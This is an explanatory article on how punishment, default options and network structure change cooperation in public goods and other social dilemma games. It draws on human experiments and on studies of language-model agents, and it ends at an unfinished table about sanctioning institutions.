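# How punishment, default options and network structure change cooperation among the same agents

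## What does it mean to change the rules and keep the agents the same?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face one, as do flatmates who share a kitchen. Economists, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers study social dilemmas using small games played for points or money. Cooperation in these games depends heavily on the rules as well as on who is playing.

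*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes a group of four students who played a ten-round game twice. In the last round of the first game, none of them contributed anything to the common pot. The experimenters then let group members pay to reduce one another's earnings, and in the last round of the second game the same four students contributed everything they had.

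Language-model agents show gaps of a similar size. A language-model agent is a large language model that is given a role, a history and a set of actions to choose from. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each one to maximise its own points. Under the plain rules, the models achieved about 7% of the possible gain from full cooperation. When they could agree on binding payments to one another for particular actions, the same six models, with the same instruction, achieved 80%.

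### Three games

Most of the experiments with people use the public goods game. In Fehr and Gächter's version each of four players starts a round with 20 tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. So a player's earnings for the round are

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

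Each token a player puts in the pot is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to that player, who ends up 0.6 tokens worse off whatever the other three do.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four players | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who free rides on three contributors earns 44, while each contributor earns 24. That player would earn only 32 by contributing too. If everyone free rides, everyone earns 20. The same dilemma exists with *n* players and a return of *a* per token whenever *a* is below 1 (giving costs the giver) and *n* times *a* is above 1 (giving helps the group). Players can also give only some of their tokens. CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same return, works through a round with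 60 tokens in the pot, in which a student who put in 15 earns 29 and a student who put in 5 earns 39.

In a common-pool resource game, each player decides how much to take from a shared resource that loses value when the group takes too much. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave language models a version in which each of four players extracts between 0 and 30 tokens. The first token would pay about 2.3 points, and the payment per token falls by 0.025 with each token the group extracts. The group does best when each player takes about 11.5 tokens and earns roughly 13 points. But if three players stop at 11.5, the fourth can take 29 and earn more than 20 points, while the other three drop to about 8. If all four are selfish and clever, they settle near 18.4 tokens each and earn only about 8.5 points.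 This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can earn more by changing only their own extraction. If the group extracts more than 92 tokens in total, the resource collapses and pays nothing.

The donation game is simpler, with two players who each have two options. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. In the payoff table of *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), two cooperators earn b − c each, two defectors earn 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, so the game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Theorists like it because a single ratio, b/c, captures how much cooperation is worth. When c is close to b, cooperation produces almost no net gain, and *Simple evolution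 drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that it becomes a pure transfer from one player to the other.

### How to count cooperation

Researchers mainly report cooperation as the mean contribution, the share of choices that count as cooperative, or the players' earnings after subtracting the cost of any punishment.

The choice of measure hardly matters in the donation game. A player either cooperates or doesn't, and each act of cooperation adds the same b − c to the total, so the share of cooperative choices equals the share of the possible gain that the players realise. In games where players choose how much to cooperate, the two measures can rank players differently. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports both cooperation rates and average contributions for language models in a contribution game with 20 tokens. Claude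 cooperated more often than Gemini (100% of choices versus 96%), but Gemini contributed more on average (12.0 tokens versus 10.0).

Earnings matter most when players can punish, because punishment lowers the earnings of both the punisher and the target. In Fehr and Gächter's game, players see what everyone contributed and can then assign punishment points to each other. Each point takes away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher pays 1 token for one point and 2 for two, and the price then rises faster, to 30 tokens for ten.

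Suppose three players contribute everything, the fourth contributes nothing, and each of the three assigns the fourth two punishment points. The free rider loses 60% of 44 tokens and keeps 17.6, while the contributors pay 2 each and keep 22. The punishment makes free riding unprofitable, as intended. Yet the group earns 83.6 tokens in total, barely more than the 80 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Reporting only the mean contribution, 15 out of 20 tokens, would make the round look like a success.

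### Punishment, defaults and networks as rules

Social scientists use "institution" to mean a set of rules of interaction, which determine who meets whom, what they see, what they can do to each other, and what happens if they do nothing. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) defines the term similarly for simulations with language models, and also includes the order in which agents act and the procedure that combines their actions into one outcome. Some institutions are so ordinary that they are easy to overlook, such as the rule in CORE Econ's instructions that forbids students to talk during the game.

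Punishment changes what agents can do to each other. Under peer punishment, a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's, as in the example above. Under a central sanction, an authority or the system itself imposes the penalty, and no individual player has to give up payoff to impose it.

A default option is a pre-selected choice, and the term covers two different arrangements. An inaction default takes effect if the agent does nothing. Under an opt-out system for organ donation, for example, people who never fill in a form count as donors. A pre-filled value is shown to the agent, who must still confirm or change it. Montero-Porras and colleagues study pre-filled values. They give the model an extraction for the round, such as 18 tokens, and tell it that it may pick another number. A person might stick with a default to save effort, but the model saves none by doing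 so, because it has to answer with a number either way.

In a network, each agent plays only with its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. An agent's number of neighbours is its degree, written k. The links are fixed in some experiments, while in others the agents can cut links and form new ones.

It makes sense to study pre-filled values alongside punishment and network structure, because somebody other than the agent chooses them and they can shift what a whole group takes from a resource. One could still object that a pre-filled value isn't a rule, since it leaves the agent every option it had before. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, doesn't count reformatting as institutional change if it leaves both the available information and the rules of action as they were, and a pre-filled value is close to that kind of reformatting.

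### Holding the agents fixed

To attribute a change in behaviour to a rule, a researcher has to change the rule and keep the agents the same. How to do this depends on the kind of agent.

Because experimenters cannot copy people, they assign them to rules at random. Apart from the rule, the groups then differ only by chance, and those differences average out as the number of groups grows. This holds the population fixed across rules, though not the individuals. The relevant sample size is often the number of groups rather than the number of people, because four players who react to one another for ten rounds do not provide four independent observations.

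A researcher can copy a language model and run it with the same goal instructions under each rule. Chupilkin did this in a small market with four buyers, four sellers and fixed private values and costs, changing only the trading procedure. The buyers and sellers realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed offers to a central clearing procedure, but only 56.4% when they were paired at random to bargain. A market isn't a social dilemma, but the same method can be used to study one.

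This kind of comparison was harder to make with earlier artificial agents. A hand-written program for a repeated prisoner's dilemma has no instructions for signing a contract, and a program trained by trial and error in one game has learned nothing about another. Tewolde and colleagues argue that for such agents it is difficult even to define "the same" agent under different rules. A language model, by contrast, can read a description of any game and play it.

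Han writes performance as a function of the task, the institution I and the model's capability m. An institutional intervention changes I while keeping m fixed, and a capability intervention does the reverse by swapping in another model. Because new rules often bring longer prompts and extra steps, which might help by themselves, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the institution. Han therefore adds a control that keeps the whole procedure but disables its informative part, and credits the institution only with the gain that disappears in this control.

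In computer simulations of evolving populations "the same agents" has its most literal meaning. These agents have no goals and read no instructions. Each has a strategy, cooperate or defect, and an update rule determines how strategies spread from one agent to the next. The researcher keeps the update rule and changes the network. Keeping it is essential, as the results collected in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* make plain. They concern the donation game on a network where every agent has k neighbours:

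- Cooperation prevails if b/c is greater than k when an agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place.
- It prevails only if b/c is greater than k + 2 when agents imitate their neighbours or stay as they are.
- It never prevails when an agent first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a neighbour.

With four neighbours and a cost of 1, the benefit must exceed 4 for selection to favour cooperation under the first update rule and 6 under the second, while no benefit is large enough under the third. A researcher who changed the network and the update rule together could not tell which change had caused a difference in cooperation.

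### Comparing two groups, or moving one

Researchers can run the comparison with people by putting different groups under different rules, or by having one group play under the first rule and then the second. Using one group keeps differences between individuals out of the comparison, so the study can detect an effect with fewer participants. However, what people learn under the first rule may carry over to the second.

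Ten of Fehr and Gächter's groups kept the same members throughout and played both with and without punishment. Four played with punishment first, and six played without it first. Nobody knew during the first half that a second half would follow. Across all ten groups, the mean contribution was 17.0 tokens with punishment and 7.5 without. In the first half alone, the average was about 16.1 tokens for the groups that started with punishment and 7.6 for those that started without. The order therefore made little difference, at least for this rule and over ten rounds, although four groups against six is a small sample.

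Here, adding punishment also changed what players could see. Players who could punish saw what each member of their group had contributed, while players who couldn't saw only the total. Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which players without punishment also saw the individual figures, and contributions stayed the same. The check was useful because changing a rule usually also changes what players know.

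Carry-over is a more serious problem elsewhere. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which people who had played repeated games that strongly favoured cooperation later gave away more money in a separate task than people whose games had not. Carry-over is a practical concern for defaults because most countries that now adopt opt-out organ donation previously had opt-in. *When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default* starts from the hypothesis that the old rule leaves people in an uncooperative frame of mind, which reduces the benefit of the new one.

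### How far "the same agents" can be taken

An institution can change the dispositions that the experimenter hoped to hold constant, because people learn. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public goods games side by side and enforced cooperation in only one of them. Cooperation generally rose in the other game too. In the working paper of the same study, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) put this spillover at up to 30 to 40 percent of the institution's direct effect. Participants also came to expect more cooperation from others and became more willing to match it. Random assignment still identifies the rule's effect, but that effect includes slight changes in the participants' dispositions.

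A language model doesn't have this problem in the same form. Its weights don't change between runs, and an earlier game can affect its choices only if the researcher includes that game in the prompt. Researchers can therefore test the same model under both rules without one test influencing the other, which they can't do with a person. But a new rule reaches the model as new text in its prompt, and the wording can affect its choices as well as the rule. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that rewording the single sentence that presents a pre-filled value could take a model from mostly ignoring the value to mostly adopting it. The model itself may also change, because companies update the systems behind their products. Chupilkin warns that rerunning the identical experiment later may not reproduce his figures.

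## Why would the same agents cooperate more under different rules?

If the agents stay the same, a new rule can change their behaviour only by changing something they respond to. It can change what agents gain or lose from each action, or what they expect others to do. Where a group could settle into more than one stable pattern of play, the rule can lead it into one of them. It can also change who meets whom, so that cooperators mostly deal with other cooperators. Real rules often do several of these at once, but the effects of some last longer than others.

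### Making free riding unprofitable

In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes nothing instead of all 20 tokens gains 0.6 × 20 = 12 tokens. Suppose each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, a fixed price that is simpler than the rising one Fehr and Gächter used. Spending four tokens to punish the free rider cancels the gain exactly, and spending a fifth makes free riding worse than contributing. A free rider alongside three full contributors would then end up with 29 tokens instead of 44, less than the 32 from contributing. More generally, a player who holds back x tokens gains 0.6x, so the others have to spend slightly more than 0.2x to deter it.

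This assumes that punishment is certain. If a free rider expects it only half the time, the others must be ready to spend more than eight tokens. If the chance is one in four, no penalty is large enough, because losing all 44 tokens a quarter of the time costs 11 on average, and free riding gains 12. In a public goods experiment, Sousa (2010) found that the sanction did not promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

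If spending five tokens on punishment makes the free rider start giving 20 tokens a round, each of the other three players earns 8 tokens more in every later round. But they earn this whether or not they helped to punish, so a selfish player would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Cooperating but leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding. Punishing the people who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because that costs tokens too and selfish players would again leave it to others.

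In the last round, punishing can't bring any future gain, so a selfish player won't punish, and selfish players have no reason to contribute. Punishing in the second-to-last round therefore can't increase cooperation in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If everyone is selfish and everyone knows it, adding the power to punish changes nothing. Peer punishment can only work if some players are willing to lose money to punish others, or if players suspect that some are.

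The calculation also treats people's motives as fixed. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experimental studies and found that explicit incentives often weaken people's willingness to help, and sometimes strengthen it. A fine that offsets the 12-token gain may therefore have a smaller or larger effect on cooperation than the calculation suggests.

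### What people expect others to give

Many people will give up money to cooperate if others do too. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* with 44 students in Zurich, using the same four-player game. The students wrote down how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then made these answers binding for one member of each group, so any answer could cost real money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

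Half of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave less than the others did. Conditional cooperation is hard to explain by plain altruism or the pleasure of giving. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that, in the standard public goods game, a person with either motive would give the same amount whatever the others did.

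A rule can raise contributions without changing anyone's payoffs if it makes people more optimistic about each other, and even a game's name may have this effect. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, mention evidence that people contribute more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". They suggest that the friendlier name raises expectations of what others will do.

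However, what people then see can change their expectations. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 participants fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds in randomly reshuffled groups. Each round, participants also stated what they expected the others to give. Based on the tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round.

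To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds, changing one thing at a time. When every simulated player gave exactly what they expected others to give, and updated those expectations as the real participants had, contributions stayed near 8. When the players followed the participants' actual tables, contributions fell. Pessimism therefore resulted from the decline rather than causing it. People gave a little less than they expected from others, saw the lower total, and lowered their expectations. Free riders sped up the decline but were not necessary for it. The average table is close to 0.96 + 0.425 × (what the others give), and a group in which everyone followed it would drift down to about 1.7 tokens each.

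The tables understate how much people cooperated in practice. Over the ten rounds, participants followed their expectations of others more closely than their own tables implied, especially early on.

### Why some pushes fade and others last

In a simple model with numbers chosen for illustration, each player contributes 0.8 times what the others gave on average in the previous round. If a default raised everyone's contribution to 10 tokens in the first round only, its effect would fade, with contributions falling to 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3 over the next five rounds.

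Suppose a rule makes each player willing to give 2 tokens more in every round, for instance because the threat of punishment reduces the gain from free riding. Each player then contributes 2 + 0.8 × (what the others gave), and contributions approach 10 tokens per player from any starting point, including zero. The direct effect of the rule is only 2 tokens, but the total effect is 10 because players give more when others do. If the rule is removed, contributions start to decline again.

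A one-time push can last if the response is S-shaped. Imagine that each player gives everything once the others' average passes some personal threshold, and nothing below it. If most thresholds lie in the middle of the range, the average response is weak at first, then steep, then flat. One such curve, again an illustration, is

next contribution = 20x² / (x² + 64),

where x is what the others gave in the previous round. Contributions repeat themselves at 0, 4 and 16 tokens. The levels at 0 and 16 are stable, because a group that strays a little from either one returns to it. The level at 4 is a tipping point.

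| Round | 0.8 × others, one push to 10 | 2 + 0.8 × others, starting at 0 | S-shaped, push to 3 | S-shaped, push to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

A push to 3 tokens dies out within five rounds, while a push to 5 leads the group towards 16. A small difference at the start can therefore lead two groups of identical people under identical rules to very different outcomes, and a rule that applies only at the start can decide which outcome a group reaches. Fischbacher and Gächter's averages show no sign of a second stable level in the plain public goods game, because their fitted line crosses the line of exact matching only once, near the bottom. Pushes are more likely to last in games whose rules create several equilibria,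 as punishment does.

### Putting cooperators together

Suppose four people always contribute 20 tokens and four never contribute. If they are split into two groups with two of each type, contributors earn 16 and free riders earn 36. If the contributors are in one group and the free riders in the other, contributors earn 32 and free riders earn 20. The regrouping makes contributors earn more than free riders, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

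The total is 208 tokens with or without sorting, so sorting by itself creates no wealth here. It raises cooperation because conditional cooperators who no longer see free riders have less reason to cut back. Where agents copy successful neighbours, as in many network models, sorting also leads them to copy contributors. Without sorting, most randomly drawn groups of four would include a free rider. If 23% of people are free riders, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, only about 35% of such groups contain none.

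### When a few willing punishers are enough

Fehr and Schmidt offered an explanation of why some people pay to punish and when that is enough. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they are behind others and, usually less strongly, when they are ahead. Player i, in a group of n players with earnings x, has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

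where the sums run over the other players. The parameter α measures how much it hurts to be behind and β how much it hurts to be ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

In the theory, one free rider in a group of four is enough to stop everyone from contributing when there is no punishment. Contributing a token costs 0.6 tokens and brings at most β in relief from being ahead, so anyone with β below 0.6 contributes nothing. Suppose the other three contribute everything. Each earns 24 tokens against the free rider's 44, and the dislike of being behind reduces their utility to 24 − 6.7α. A contributor who switches to zero earns 36, the same as the free rider and 20 more than each remaining contributor, and the dislike of being ahead reduces that utility to 36 − 13.3β. Continuing to contribute is better only if 13.3β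 − 6.7α exceeds 12. Since α is at least as large as β, and β is below 1, the left side is always below 6.7, so contributors do better by switching. Fehr and Schmidt prove that no lower positive level of contributions is an equilibrium either.

With punishment, a few people can hold the whole group to full contribution even if everyone else is selfish. Fehr and Schmidt call them "conditionally cooperative enforcers". Write p for the price of removing one token from another player, a for the return per token in the pot and m for the number of enforcers. Full contribution is an equilibrium if every enforcer has β of at least 1 − a and

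p < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (m − 1)(α + β)].

Suppose a group of four has one free rider, one enforcer and two contributors who don't punish. Each token spent on punishment takes five from the free rider, so p is 0.2. By spending one token, the enforcer closes the gap to the free rider by four tokens but falls one token behind each of the other two contributors. The enforcer's total disadvantage shrinks by two tokens, which is worth the token spent if α is above 1.5.

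If one token removes only three, as in the deterrence calculation, punishing closes the gap to the free rider by two tokens but opens two new gaps of one token each. The enforcer has spent a token and is as far behind overall as before, so a lone enforcer will never punish, however strong the dislike of inequality. Two enforcers will punish if α exceeds 3 − β for both, or 2.4 when β is 0.6. With three enforcers and the same β, α only has to exceed 0.9. Small changes in how much a token removes can therefore decide whether one enforcer is enough.

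The selfish players in this equilibrium contribute under threat of punishment but never punish anyone themselves, which makes them second-order free riders. Cooperation survives because the enforcers mind the advantage people gain by not contributing more than the smaller advantage contributors gain by not punishing. The enforcers don't have to punish anyone as long as the threat keeps everyone contributing.

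But the same conditions also allow equilibria at every lower level of contribution, including zero. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contribution, a natural focal point because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal. This is plausible for four people with identical endowments, but less so when players benefit unequally from the pot. Fehr and Schmidt predict that enough asymmetry makes cooperation impossible, even with punishment.

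### Which minority sets the outcome

In this theory, a strong dislike of being behind can lower or raise cooperation, depending on the rules. It makes people quicker to stop contributing when they cannot punish, and readier to punish when they can. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue more generally that incentives determine whether a selfish minority or a cooperative one sets the outcome for everybody. A few selfish people can produce a non-cooperative result if their behaviour gives the others a reason to imitate them, and a few cooperative people can produce a cooperative result if their behaviour makes cooperation worthwhile for the selfish.

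Even the order of moves can determine whether a selfish or a fair-minded player controls the outcome. Suppose two players have 20 tokens each, and each token contributed returns 0.7 to both players. Both earn 28 if both contribute, and 20 if neither does. A lone contributor earns 14 while the other player earns 34. One player is selfish and the other is fair-minded, with β above 0.3. If they choose simultaneously, the selfish player keeps everything, the fair-minded player anticipates this and does the same, and both earn 20. If the selfish player moves first and knows who is moving second, contributing is profitable because the fair-minded player will match it, and both earn 28. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments by Watabe and colleagues and by Hayashi and colleagues in which first movers in sequential prisoner's dilemmas cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

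### Are these preferences fitted after the fact?

Inequity aversion theory can fit a lot of behaviour because it adds two adjustable numbers per person to the utility function. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the theory as a case study of what they saw as lax standards in the field. In their rejoinder, they maintained that Fehr and Schmidt's data do not support the claims made for the theory.

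In their defence, Fehr and Schmidt say they took their numbers from the ultimatum game and applied them to other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. From the usual offers and rejections, they assumed that 10% of people have an α of 4, another 30% an α of 1, and 40% a β of 0.6. These figures imply that 61% of random groups of four can sustain full contribution under punishment when p = 0.2. In the last round of Fehr and Gächter's punishment game, about 80% of players contributed everything. The figures also imply that fewer than 3% of groups can sustain any cooperation in a typical game without punishment, with a return of 0.5. Across the studies Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players contributed nothing in the last round.

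The match is respectable, but some of it depends on convenient choices. The ultimatum data imply only that 40% of people have a β above 0.5, while the calculation uses 0.6, exactly the minimum an enforcer needs when the return is 0.4. At 0.55, nobody in the assumed population would qualify, and the 61% would fall to zero. The calculation also assumes that the people who most dislike being behind also most dislike being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt admit is not fully realistic. The result is also sensitive to the price of punishment. At a price of one token for three, the same assumed population gives about 20% instead of 61%.

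The theory also fails when one person simply decides how much money to give another. It predicts a gift of half or nothing, but in one experiment about 60% of people gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt respond that a curved utility function would fix this, but critics object to this kind of repair. Fehr and Schmidt also acknowledge that the theory cannot explain how play changes from round to round.

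Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism as unsubstantiated in their reply, *On inequity aversion* (2010). Eckel and Gintis (2009) also defended them in *Blaming the Messenger*, pointing to many other experiments that support the motive. A better test would be to estimate each person's α and β in one game and use them to predict what that person does in another, as Fehr and Schmidt proposed in their original paper.

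The dispute affects the percentages more than the argument about minorities. Punishment can sustain cooperation only if some people are willing to punish even at a loss to themselves and others expect them to, whether the motive is dislike of inequality, anger or a sense of what people deserve. Fehr and Gächter observed this willingness directly. Players punished free riders heavily although it brought them no material benefit, and the further someone fell below the group's standard, the more punishment they received.

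## When does punishment raise cooperation among people, and when does it fail?

The fixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment gave more than twice as much when members could punish each other. But people in a fixed group meet again in the next round, so some may punish in the hope of gaining from the free rider's better behaviour later. To remove this motive, Fehr and Gächter ran three more sessions with 72 other students and reshuffled the groups of four at random before every round. The chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%.

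Students in this experiment also gave more when they could punish, averaging 11.5 of their 20 tokens compared with 3.7 when they couldn't. Two sessions began with punishment, and contributions fell as soon as the experimenters removed it. In the third, which began without punishment, contributions sank to about 2 tokens, jumped in the first round with punishment and reached 13 by the end.

Someone who punishes a stranger gives something up to benefit other people. Elster (2005) explains that if A punishes B for free riding and never meets B again, B may cooperate more in a later game, which benefits B's next partner rather than A. Fehr and Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" in a 2002 article, and again found that cooperation flourished with punishment and broke down without it. The name describes the effect better than the motive, since Fehr and Gächter reported in the working paper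 of their first study that free riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, which grew stronger the further the free rider fell below the group's standard.

Fixed groups still did better than reshuffled ones. By the last round with punishment, most students in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, the most common contribution was 15, and only 14% of students chose it. These students could also be punished, but they had no shared history to help them work out how much the others would accept. A shared history didn't always help, since two of the ten fixed groups ended at 13.5 and 10.5 tokens per player.

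Punished players usually gave more in the next round. Among those who had given less than all their tokens, this happened in 89% of cases in fixed groups, by 4.6 tokens on average, and in 78% of cases among strangers, by 3.8 tokens. Some of this increase would probably have happened without punishment, because a person who gives unusually little in one round tends to give more in the next.

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

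In this game, if every group member gives c tokens, each player earns 20 + 0.6c before anyone punishes. Fehr and Gächter report that in the last round punishment raised earnings by roughly 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much the punishment cost.

| Last round | Mean contribution | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
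|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 3.2 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Fixed groups, punishment | 18.2 | 30.9 | about 26 |
| Reshuffled groups, no punishment | 1.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Reshuffled groups, punishment | 12.3 | 27.4 | about 23 |

Even in the last round, which was the most favourable, punishment used up about half of the extra earnings in fixed groups and about two thirds in reshuffled groups.

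At first, punishment made groups poorer. Contributions were still low, so players punished a lot, while contributions in the groups without punishment hadn't yet declined. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that punishment raises contributions but lowers groups' earnings.

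A longer game gives a group more time to recover the early losses. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in 2008 by comparing games of ten and fifty rounds. Over fifty rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't. Once high contributions were normal, players rarely had to punish because the threat was usually enough.

The losses don't fall equally on everyone. Fehr and Gächter classed students as free riders if they gave nothing in more than half of the rounds without punishment. Over ten rounds, punishment cut these students' earnings by 16% in fixed groups and 24% in reshuffled ones. They lost part of this by being punished and part by contributing 10 to 12 more tokens a round.

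### How often is punishment worth its cost?

Results from two groups of students in Zurich can't show how well punishment works in general, because every experiment fixes a group size, a price of punishment and a number of rounds. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Groups had 2 to 20 players and played 1 to 30 rounds, and versions also differed in the price of punishment and whether players could chat. The researchers recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.

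In the first wave of 320 versions, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. In the second wave, which had 20 new pairs of versions with 8 to 12 groups per version, punishment raised contributions from 74% to 82%. Efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, but this drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

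If nobody punishes or rewards anyone, efficiency on this scale equals the share of tokens contributed. Contributions of 80% would then give an efficiency of about 0.80, but the groups reached 0.63. Punishment therefore used up roughly 0.17, more than the roughly 0.07 it added by raising contributions.

One likely reason punishment achieved so little for its cost is that these players already gave 73% without it. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave about 38%, which left far more room for improvement. The extremes in the second wave fit this explanation, since the version in which punishment helped most started lower, rising from 0.63 to 0.81, than the version in which it did the most harm, which fell from 0.72 to 0.40.

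Alsobay and colleagues compare the scope of their experiment to that of the largest meta-analyses, including one by Jin and colleagues from 2024. A meta-analysis pools studies by different teams with different procedures, and journals may never have published some of the null results. Alsobay and colleagues instead ran every version themselves, with the same software and the same kind of participants, so the differences between versions come from the rules.

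### Price, talk and time

The cost-to-damage ratio, or how much a punisher pays for each token the target loses, is the most obvious possible explanation for these differences. Nikiforakis and Normann varied it in a 2008 study and found that contributions rose steadily as punishment became more damaging. At the highest level, groups contributed nearly everything and earned more than groups without punishment. Below a certain level, cooperation decayed despite the punishment, and groups earned less than those without it. This pattern fits the deterrence calculation. Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments in *Winners don’t punish* and counted only one in which punishment had increased average payoffs, a working-paper version of Nikiforakis and Normann's study.

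Alsobay and colleagues found that knowing the ratio barely helped predict how a group would do with punishment. They built a statistical model from the first wave and used it to predict how each group in the second wave would do with punishment, given the rules and the result without punishment. The model explained 53% of the variation. Its predictions hardly got worse when the researchers scrambled the information about the ratio, but its error rose by 60% when they scrambled the information about whether players could chat. They also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to make the same predictions. None did better than the model, and the academics as a group did no better than laypeople.

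These results conflict less than they seem to. In Nikiforakis and Normann's version of the game, which has no chat or rewards, cooperation depends almost entirely on the threat of punishment, so the strength of punishment should matter a great deal. The same ratio can matter little on average across hundreds of versions, many of which also had chat or rewards. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that, for this ratio, their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave. It would be rash to conclude from their result that a designer can ignore the cost of punishment in a game without communication.

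The finding about communication is firmer, because it was by far the strongest predictor and its effect was always in the same direction. Why talking helps is less certain. Players who can talk may agree on how much everyone should give, which Fehr and Gächter's strangers couldn't do. They can also decide who will punish a free rider, so that three people don't all pay to do it when one would be enough. Alsobay and colleagues suggest both explanations but didn't test them.

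In Alsobay and colleagues' data, extra rounds made punishment more effective only if players could talk, and the improvement was smaller if players could see one another's earnings. Seeing earnings may discourage punishers, because they learn that people who left the punishing to others earned more. The finding about talking seems to conflict with the fifty-round experiment, where groups gained from a long game without talking. But Alsobay and colleagues' longest games had thirty rounds, and groups that can't talk may need longer to earn back what they lose at the start.

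### Do people choose to live with punishment?

If punishment is costly at first and profitable later, people might refuse to join a group that allows it and never discover the profit. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied this in 2006 with 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*).

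Participants played in populations of 12 for 30 rounds, and each chose between two groups at the start of every round. Both groups played a public goods game in which the pot grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. The round then ended in one group, while members of the other could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Everyone received 20 tokens for the game and another 20 after it, so a player earned 40 in a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything and nobody punished. Before choosing again, participants saw the average contributions and earnings in both groups so far.

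In the original experiment, 63% of participants started in the group without sanctions, where they earned 44.3 tokens, compared with 39.2 in the group with sanctions. By the last round, 93% were in the group with sanctions. Its members gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum.

Because people chose their own group, comparing the two groups in any one round doesn't measure the effect of the rule. Cooperative people may prefer the group where they can punish. But that preference can't explain the end of the experiment, when almost everyone was in the group with punishment and giving almost everything, including people who had started in the other group. The experiment can't separate the effect of punishment from that of rewards, because the same group had both.

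All of the original findings that Lo Iacono and colleagues had chosen in advance to test held up in five of the seven cities, the exceptions being Oxford and Warsaw. The last column of the table shows roughly how much sanctions cost each member who had them, calculated as what they would have earned from their contributions alone minus what they did earn.

| Last round | Chose sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions | Earnings with / without sanctions | Cost of sanctions per member |
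|---|---|---|---|---|
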